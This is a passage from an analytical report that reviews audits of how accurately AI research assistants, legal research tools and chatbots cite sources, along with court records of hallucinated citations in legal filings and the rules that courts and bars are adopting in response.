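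No product appears in both the Stanford and the Vals audits, so the rise from 65% accurate to about 80% can't show that legal research tools improved between 2024 and 2025, although they very likely did. Lexis+ AI's similar scores in the first audit (65%) and the survey test (64%) are a coincidence and don't show two years without progress, because the second test used a separate survey feature on yes-or-no questions, where guessing alone gets about half right.

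The audits agree fairly well where they overlap. The Vals questions included one fifty-state survey, and every participant had trouble with it. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers reached the right answer without adequate sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the others. Comparing the laws of several states still seems to be a weak point, so a lawyer should expect to check every entry.

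### What is known about the products of 2026

No comparably large audit appears to cover the current versions of Lexis and Westlaw. Afane and colleagues published their audit in March 2026, two months before LexisNexis launched its latest version of Lexis+ with Protégé. Most newer tests examine the models that such products use rather than the products themselves.

Legal Research Bench, another Vals AI test, is the closest to a research product. As *Thomson* (2026) describes it, a model gets a legal question, up to three hours, and tools for searching CourtListener and the web. GPT-5.4 then grades the answer against a list of criteria that experts wrote for that question. The answer passes only if it meets every criterion, because a partly correct legal answer can look sound while omitting something critical. The test has 413 questions, and Vals AI holds back 208 for scoring.

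*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the pass rate rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October. Current models with search therefore still fail at least one criterion on 45% of the questions. The failure could be a false citation or just an omitted detail, so the rate of serious errors is at most 45% and may be lower. A commercial product might do better if it has a better database, or worse if it uses a cheaper model.

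Vendors and law firms run their own tests but seldom publish the results. *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (Dickason, 2026) describes how LexisNexis compares its own platform with general models, with and without a connection to its database. Dickason writes that LexisNexis requires the same question to always get a consistent answer, but he gives no figures. The law firm Allens (2025) benchmarks several legal products but left Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI out of its published report on how models handle Australian law.

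The Singapore Academy of Law let the testing company Resaro examine its research assistant, LawNet AI, and published a case study. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* reports that small changes in the wording of a legal question can change the correct answer, so a test question needs enough context to have only one correct answer. Resaro also found that it had to measure citations and completeness as well as correctness. A separate Singapore benchmark includes Harvey and LawNet AI, but the only account of it among this report's sources is an anonymous post on an Indian legal forum, which is no basis for judging either product.

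Anecdotes suggest that misgrounded citations have persisted in legal research products since 2024. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender complained that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle, such as in an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither account gives an error rate, but both describe a kind of error that linking to a real case does not prevent.

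## Audits of AI assistants that search the web

People also take legal, medical and news questions to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, which search the web and put links beside their claims. Several have a "deep research" mode, which searches many times and writes a long report with dozens of links. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they open the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Auditors open the links in bulk, or have experts read the answers, to find out what users who don't open them are missing.

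### Three checks on a link

An auditor can check whether a web citation's link opens, whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the claim.

A web page, like a court opinion, can easily be on topic without supporting the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y". The search finds pages that mention X and Y, whether the researchers found that the treatment worked, found that it didn't, or studied something else. In another example, a chemistry agent planned its syntheses correctly but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

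Nobody can run the third check on a page that doesn't open. Some studies leave such links out of the score, which can make a worse assistant score higher than a better one. The following figures are invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the report | 100 | 100 |
| Links that open | 100 | 82 |
| Dead links to pages that once existed | 0 | 5 |
| Links to pages that never existed | 0 | 13 |
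| Pages that support the claim | 60 | 52 |
| Support, counting only links that open | 60% | 63% |
| Support, counting all links | 60% | 52% |

B scores higher if the auditor drops the failed links, even though a user who clicks on one of B's links is less likely to find support. Even if all five dead pages supported their claims when they were online, B would only reach 57%.

All three checks miss claims that have no link. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents. One of them, Tongyi Deep Research, came second on factuality but scored close to zero on citations because it rarely linked its claims to sources. An audit of links should therefore also report how many claims have no link.

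### Telling invented links from dead ones

Court decisions have a volume and page number that a program can look up, but there is no complete index of web pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, as a substitute. Their program requests each link and, if the request fails, looks for an archived copy. A copy shows that the link once worked, and a link without one counts as hallucinated. The program doesn't count a refusal (error 403) as a failure, because many publishers block automated requests.

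The rates that Rao and colleagues report could be somewhat too high, because a real page that the archive never copied counts as invented. They describe the rates as minimums, partly because gaps in the archive could make invented links look dead, but such gaps mostly have the opposite effect.

They applied the method to answers from ten models and agents to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links for this part of the study, but the ten systems in the results account for only 23,269. The table shows six of the ten systems.

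| | Links | Did not open | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |

Gemini's deep research agent averaged 113 links per question, about 15 of which were invented. OpenAI's averaged 41, of which one or two were invented.

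Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two such agents, and nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight ordinary models. The two agents seem to differ because of how each company built them. An agent that can only cite pages it has visited shouldn't invent any links, and Rao and colleagues suggest OpenAI's may work more like this.

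GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models with search were probably writing some links from memory. None of their failed links had an archived copy to show that the page had once existed. A model that copied its links from search results would sometimes include one that had recently stopped working. The evidence is limited, however, because each of the four models produced only 300 to 400 links.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the checker couldn't classify, usually because of a paywall or a block on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of those in a real browser, 11% were dead. Counting such dead links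 raises the failure rates after correction to roughly 1% to 3%, which is still a large improvement.

The checker didn't help every model. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller one, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers failed. The checker also tests only whether a page exists, so a model can satisfy it by replacing an invented link with any working one, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

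### Whether the page supports the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, carried out all three checks on reports from 14 models. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, used these steps:

1. An agent searches the web and writes a report with links.
2. An ordinary program, not a model, splits the report into sentences and pairs each with its links. A link at the end of a passage also applies to the sentences before it that have no link of their own.
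3. Another program downloads each cited page. The link fails if the page is missing, blocked or too slow.
4. A model judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page, or about 800 words, and decides whether it is on the same topic as the sentence.
5. A model judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain.

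Onweller and colleagues call the last result "factual accuracy", but it measures groundedness.

| | Links that opened | Pages on topic | Pages that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5 models) | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI (4 models) | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2 models) | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models (3) | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

For the first three companies, links nearly always led to a working page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support score, 76.8%, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 54.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 58.8%, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%.

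The support scores may be too low. The rule about passages assigns a link to earlier sentences that the model may not have cited it for. The judge could also have missed support that appears late in a long page, if it received the same shortened text as in the relevance check. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

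The test may also have been smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but the models' rates of producing a usable report include 16.7%, 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, which are all possible with 30 questions but not with 130. If each model did answer 30 questions, the score for Pixtral Large, an open model, comes from only five reports.

The two link audits got very different results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Onweller and colleagues found that 1.1% of its links failed, while Rao and colleagues found 9.4% in a larger test, even though they counted failures more leniently. The tests used different questions and different software around the model. In Onweller and colleagues' test, PwC's agent had instructions on how to format its links and how much to search. Rao and colleagues asked the model for an answer with a numbered list of sources. A failure rate therefore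 applies to the model in a particular setup, not to the model alone.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: on topic | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: on topic | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
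| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude, while nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. The abstract's figure of "approximately 42% on average" is the average of these two falls, in percentage points. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. A model that has read dozens of pages on one subject may credit a fact to the wrong page.

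That is plausible, but a longer report may also contain more specific claims, which are harder to support than the general statements a model can make after two tool calls. The samples seem small, too. Claude's scores at 50 calls are consistent with 30 supported claims out of 49, and a sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 14 points. Claude's decline after 50 calls is well within that margin.

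GPT-5.4's scores in the table are also hard to reconcile with its score on the main test. It scored 47.7% on the main test, higher than at any setting in the table except two tool calls, even though Onweller and colleagues report that the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls in that test. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A user can sensibly conclude that a long list of working links is no evidence that the assistant read the pages carefully.

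### Grading whole reports against experts' criteria

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, grades the whole report, because a report can have perfect links and still leave out what the user needed. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's deep research product, chosen because the user had reacted badly to the previous answer. A model removed personal details and made each request more specific. Doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and other experts then wrote roughly 39 criteria per task, with help from a model.

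Most criteria earn points and some deduct them. The score is

(points earned − points deducted) / maximum points

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a medical task has a maximum of 300 points and a report earns 270, or 90%. One piece of harmful guidance with a penalty of 50 would lower the score to 73%. The largest penalty, 500 points for a dangerous recommendation, would lower it to zero.

Perplexity's own product, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest overall (70.5%) and on citations (64.6%). Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search scored 56.2% on citations, Gemini's deep research agent 51.5% and OpenAI's 45.8%. The citation criteria carry different weights and mainly concern whether the report cites the right primary documents, so the scores are not shares of correct links. Without the weights, Perplexity's product met 75.1% of the citation criteria.

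Law and medicine have the highest share of criteria that deduct points, at about 14% and 13% compared with an average of 11%. These shares reflect what the experts worried about rather than how often the systems went wrong. The leading system scored highest in law, at 90.2%, and scored 80.5% in medicine. But only about a tenth of the criteria in those two fields concern citations, so a law report with poor sources could still score 90%. The 100 tasks cover ten fields, so each field has few tasks.

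Scores varied widely depending on which model was the judge. Perplexity's product scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. Zhong and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, which is true of the first four places but not of those below. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed OpenAI's o3 agent by 5 points when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, but led it by 9 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was.

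Perplexity's top ranking warrants some caution because the company built the test from its own users' requests. However, the experts had to revise the criteria or the task whenever Perplexity's product scored above 90% during development, which worked against the company.

### Medical sources

The best-known audit of the sources that models cite in medical answers is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. A model splits each answer into statements, a program downloads the cited pages, and a model judge decides whether the pages support each statement. The study covered seven models, 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support.

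GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained unsupported statements. These statements must have been concentrated in some answers, because an even spread would have affected far more of them. The judge agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors about 88% of the time, which is good, but the 12% disagreement could move a rate of 30% by several points in either direction.

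According to Rao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that only 40% to 70% of links were valid when models had no search, and concluded that models with search avoid inventing links. Rao and colleagues' newer link audit casts doubt on that conclusion. In its second test, which covered 32 academic and professional fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine failed to open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The failure rates in medicine were 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these pages had existed but had since moved or closed.

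These figures don't show how the assistants of late 2026 cite medical sources. The models tested in SourceCheckup are now at least two years old, and Rao and colleagues checked whether medical links open, not whether the pages support the advice.

### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" According to the German broadcaster DW, journalists assessed 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

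According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% of the answers had a significant problem of some kind and 31% had a sourcing problem. The EBU reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. So sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems, as in the audits of deep research.

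Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure of 45% doesn't describe any of the four well.

The BBC had run a smaller study with the same method in February 2025 and found significant problems in more than half the answers. The later study's result suggests a slight improvement, but it added many countries and languages, so the two totals aren't quite comparable. The organisers hoped to continue the audit on a rolling basis, according to DW, but in July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the figures from October 2025.

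A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave a more favourable result than the broadcasters' audit. In August 2026 they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Both results can be right because an assistant can reject a false story and still attach the wrong link to its explanation. The assistants had also had ten months to improve.

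A separate problem is that chatbots can link correctly to unreliable sources. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on material from Russian state outlets under European sanctions. An answer that accurately repeats a propaganda article and links to it would pass all three checks, as with the bixonimania preprint.

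### Chatbots that give legal advice

In November 2026, Escher, Elliott and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They measured whether chatbots presented with people's legal problems gave advice that American law reserves for lawyers, not whether the answers were correct. In most states, a person without a licence may explain the law in general but may not apply it to someone's situation.

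Escher and colleagues collected 65 court decisions about people who had given legal help without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each case into a conversation with three requests. In one, an Ohio couple who have fallen behind on their mortgage ask which documents to file in court, then ask the chatbot to write them, and finally ask whether they should cite any other authorities. The researchers ran every conversation through 23 models, three times with the user's state included and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses.

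A model judge classified 58.4% of the responses as legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. The 58.4% is not an error rate, because in the Ohio case a response counts as advice if it names any specific authority to support the couple's claims, whether it cites a real and relevant case or invents one.

The judge was also only moderately reliable. The two researchers who labelled 102 responses agreed with each other at a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78, but the judge agreed with them at only 0.62 and 0.59. That is good enough to show large differences between models, but small ones could come from the judge's errors.

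Newer models gave legal advice more often, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). Escher and colleagues link this to companies' efforts to reduce refusals. For example, Claude Fable 5 gave advice 36 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic removed legal advice from its list of hazards between the two releases. But Fable 5 was also Anthropic's top paid model, while Haiku was the default for free users. Size and date are also hard to separate across the whole series, because nearly all the models from 2023 and 2024 are small open ones and many of the newest are large commercial ones.

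The evidence that newer models recommend lawyers less often is weaker. Escher and colleagues report it as a finding, but the trend could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). Overall, 81% of responses suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organisation, and 61.5% firmly recommended one. After the first request, 22 of the 23 models recommended legal help less often, typically by about 13 percentage points, a drop that a single-question test would have missed.

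The study's better evidence about quality comes from four lawyers, who each reviewed ten conversations in their own field. They found some invented material, such as a recommendation to submit documents that don't exist, but they mostly criticized the chatbots for what they failed to ask. In a conversation about a car accident, a chatbot didn't ask about neurological injuries, which clients often overlook. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots gave them legal tactics without first asking, as a lawyer would have, about their finances and whether selling the house themselves would leave them better off. An immigration lawyer warned that a chatbot's list of recommended forms was incomplete, so the application might be rejected.

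Checking links or citations would not find these faults. But the sample is small. The lawyers could also see which responses the researchers had labelled as unlicensed practice, and this may have made them more critical. Escher and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves and sent them through the companies' developer interfaces, so, as they acknowledge, the results can't show how often users of the ordinary apps get such advice.

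### How the design affects the result

| | Grader | Questions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | A program that tests links | Two existing sets of research and expert questions | One |
| Onweller and colleagues | A model judge | Two existing sets of research questions | One |
| *DRACO* | A model judge with experts' criteria | Rewritten requests from Perplexity users | One |
| EBU | Journalists | Common news questions | Two, counting the BBC's |
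| Escher and colleagues | A model judge, plus four lawyers on a sample | Written by researchers from court cases | One, with models from 2023 to 2026 |

Automated grading allows far larger samples than human grading. Rao and colleagues tested 168,021 links in their second set of answers, while it took the staff of 22 broadcasters to grade 3,000 answers. But a program finds only the faults its designers thought of. Experts are most useful for identifying which faults matter, and a program can then count the ones it can recognise.

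Real questions aren't always representative either. Perplexity chose requests that had gone badly, so its scores probably understate how well the systems handle ordinary ones. NPR and NewsGuard built their questions around known falsehoods, which may be easier for a chatbot to handle than breaking news because fact-checkers have already written about them.

Scores from different audits can't be combined into a trend. Changing only the judge moved one score in DRACO by 25 points, and *DRBench Pro* (2026), another test of deep research agents, warns that comparisons between benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. Measuring a trend requires repeating an audit with the same method, which is still rare. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Repeated audits are most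 needed for deep research, where the newest models in either link audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have already had several successors.

Anyone repeating a link audit should save a copy of every cited page on the day the assistant answers. Web pages change and disappear, and without a copy, a later grader can't tell whether the assistant misread a page or the page changed afterwards.

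## What court records show

Court decisions record errors that someone accepted, signed and filed in a real dispute, whereas audits record the answers a product gave to a tester. The main collection of these decisions is Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases database. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in spring 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in law, as Robert recounts in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

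### How a decision gets into the database

A decision qualifies if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is generally not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

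Each entry gives the court, date, kind of party, AI tool and outcome. It also labels the errors as fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or outdated, and notes whether they concern case law, other legal rules, or exhibits and submissions. A number after each label gives a count, but it is not always obvious what was counted. For example, the entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, while its summary names six. The other four may be fake cases cited in the invented opinions.

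Sometimes the court has not found the error. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge did not establish whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin included the case after his own checker, PelAIkan, identified at least two.

It can also be unclear whether AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where they came from. AI is still a likely source, but nobody has shown that it produced them. *The Cat Anomaly #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a smaller list, run by the company Axis Intelligence, counted the case among 48 documented AI incidents.

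The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) is more open about this uncertainty in his list of British cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He warns that his 100 entries include suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and that two entries may come from the same judgment.

### Growth, and a possible decline

| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
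| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The figures come, in order, from a post on Simon Willison's blog, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's own page, Vaquill, and Robert. The database grew by about five cases a day for most of 2026, but by three or four a day between the last two dates.

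The number of decisions per quarter also seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools.

But these figures will rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter of the decisions now known from before 2026 were added later. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's. The first quarter's figure has probably grown too, because in May Charlotin put the plateau at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

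Decisions also come well after the filings they discuss. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the plaintiffs filed their faulty brief on 22 January 2026, and the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on sanctions on 13 November. A fall in decisions in the second half of 2026 would therefore partly reflect how people used AI in the first half or earlier.

The count also depends on one person's effort. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". If he searches less, the count will fall even if the filings stay the same.

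### The missing denominator

The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI or how many of the errors in them go unnoticed. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, gives a rough figure of one documented incident per 42,000 US court cases, based on about 955 incidents in roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023.

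Clio's rate doesn't measure how risky it is to file an AI draft, because many court cases end without anyone filing a brief that cites case law, and many briefs involve no AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 million of the 40 million cases included an AI-drafted filing with citations, and that courts noticed and wrote about one in twenty of the bad ones. The same 955 incidents would then imply 955 × 20 = 19,100 bad filings, or about 1% of the AI-drafted ones, which is 400 times Clio's rate.

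Comparing collections gives some idea of what they miss. UNC Law Library reports that at the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed about 720 federal and 340 state decisions from the United States. A few days later, warnings on Lexis covered 673 federal and 216 state decisions, and those on Westlaw covered 645 and 152. The federal counts are close, but Charlotin's state count is more than twice Westlaw's. The three may define a case differently, but they probably miss more state cases than federal ones. Most American cases are filed in state courts, while federal records are all in one system, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

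Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal courts, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would improve the count of known cases but wouldn't show what share of all filings contain AI-related errors. To estimate that share, someone would have to check a random sample of filings, including those that nobody had complained about.

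Even then, some harm would not appear in court records, because a judge has no reason to write an opinion about an argument that a lawyer never made. Hicks cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily.

### Who files these papers

People without a lawyer account for most of the entries. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving them (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). In Lee's British list, the shares are 64% and 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. These shares don't show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, because they may file more AI drafts. Judges may also be quicker or slower to find their mistakes than lawyers' mistakes, but nobody has measured either difference.

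The number of lawyers caught has risen quickly. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers was 18 for 2023 and 2024 combined, 207 for 2025, and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The closest look at these lawyers is by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, took 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, dating from June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the lawyers and their firms. In 56% of the cases the lawyer represented the plaintiff, and in 31% the defendant. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and probate. Some cases involved several firms, which brought the number of firms and government offices to 129:

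| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Small firms account for most of the cases, but Pfefferkorn notes that they also make up most of the profession. Finding out whether they are more error-prone would require comparing each firm size's share of the cases with its share of court filings. A higher error rate at small firms would not be surprising, since their lawyers have fewer colleagues to check their work and may not be able to afford a full research subscription.

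Large firms make these errors too. Two firms in Pfefferkorn's sample, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each have more than 1,000 lawyers. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with invented citations, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

### Which tools they used

Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool a lawyer had used. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in 6, Claude in 5, Copilot in 4, and Gemini and the Lexis tools in 3 each. These counts add up to more than 34 because some lawyers used several tools.

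The results were similar a year later. Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Most of the other entries had only "Implied" or "Unidentified" in the tool column.

These figures don't show which tools are more reliable. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it, and a lawyer in trouble may be more willing to name a respected legal product than a free chatbot. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer blamed Bloomberg Law for a Wisconsin case that did not exist. According to Charlotin's summary, the court accepted that the error was inadvertent and denied sanctions.

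### Whether invented cases are giving way to subtler errors

As models improve, they should invent fewer cases, and a larger share of their citation errors should be real cases cited for claims they don't support. Court records don't yet clearly show this shift.

In an analysis of incidents up to mid-December 2025, Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type, with misrepresented precedents also frequent. The 50 newest entries in the database in late January 2026, which cover decisions from 9 to 23 January, give a more detailed view. Counting Charlotin's codes gives these totals, and an entry can have several:

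| Type of error | Entries, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Something fabricated | 47 |
| Case law misrepresented | 16 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Overturned case law | 2 |

Demir reports 933 matters with a misrepresented authority for October 2026. These make up 42% of the database, compared with 32% of the January sample. But that sample had only 50 entries, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the underlying share could easily have stayed the same.

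The January entries also show why the database is poorly suited to this question. Sixteen of them list misrepresented case law, but never as the only error. Fifteen of those also list a fabricated case, and the other lists false quotations. Judges and opponents probably notice a case they cannot find, and only then read the real ones closely. If chatbots stopped inventing cases, misrepresentations of real cases might well disappear from the database too, because nothing would prompt anyone to look for them.

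Exposing a misrepresentation takes much more work. In a letter decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) reviewed a motion that cited *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* as the source of a sentence on delaying discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The judge read *Deutsch*, found that it concerned an arrest warrant for contempt, and then searched other cases from Delaware and elsewhere without finding the sentence. Few judges have time to check every citation in every motion this way.

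### Three failures of checking

Richard Rollo, the lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, which he used to help draft and condense arguments. Brinsa recounts that he left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. When the defendants reported fabricated quotations, Rollo complained that they had gone to the court without speaking to him first. The judge replied that there was "nothing to negotiate". Rollo's knowledge of hallucinations evidently did not help, because he had left the reading of the cases to others.

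Other courts have refused to let lawyers rely on each other in this way. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed for the company Lexos had broken Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers, although it released one of them from further sanctions.

The second failure involved CoCounsel, a specialist assistant from Thomson Reuters, which a lawyer admitted using in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026. According to Vaquill, the appeals court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The decision can't show how often CoCounsel makes errors, but it establishes that a lawyer who bought a reputable product still has to read the cases.

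In the third, from Mississippi, lawyers on both sides cited cases that do not exist. The judge removed lawyers from the case, according to *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026). Courts usually count on opponents to expose each other's bad citations, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*. When both sides file unchecked AI output, only the court is left to catch the errors.

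### Errors by prosecutors and judges

The database also includes filings by officials. One January entry, *Kjoller v. California*, concerns a prosecutor's filing that contained a fabricated case and misrepresented others. In a separate matter, a federal prosecutor blamed false quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake, but did not disclose that the quotations came from an AI platform. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's internal investigators found he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

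Demir notes that it also includes judges' own orders. Bloomberg Law reports that Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised two judges in 2025 for issuing faulty rulings. Entries about judges are rare. By Vaquill's count, only about 20 of the 1,492 American entries involve neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and these include expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges.

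A false citation in a court order can do more damage than one in a brief, because an order takes effect and later courts may rely on it. It may also be harder to catch, because the winning side has less reason to question an order in its favour than to attack an opponent's brief.

### What courts and bars now require

Lawyers had to check the authorities they cited before chatbots existed. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies that duty to generative AI, but how much checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. Several newer rules specify which checks are required. The table compares the Florida and Denver rules with two proposals that Demir describes.

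| | Status | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Supreme Court | Adopted in May 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Federal appeals court in Denver | Applies from 2027 | A human has verified every authority and quotation |
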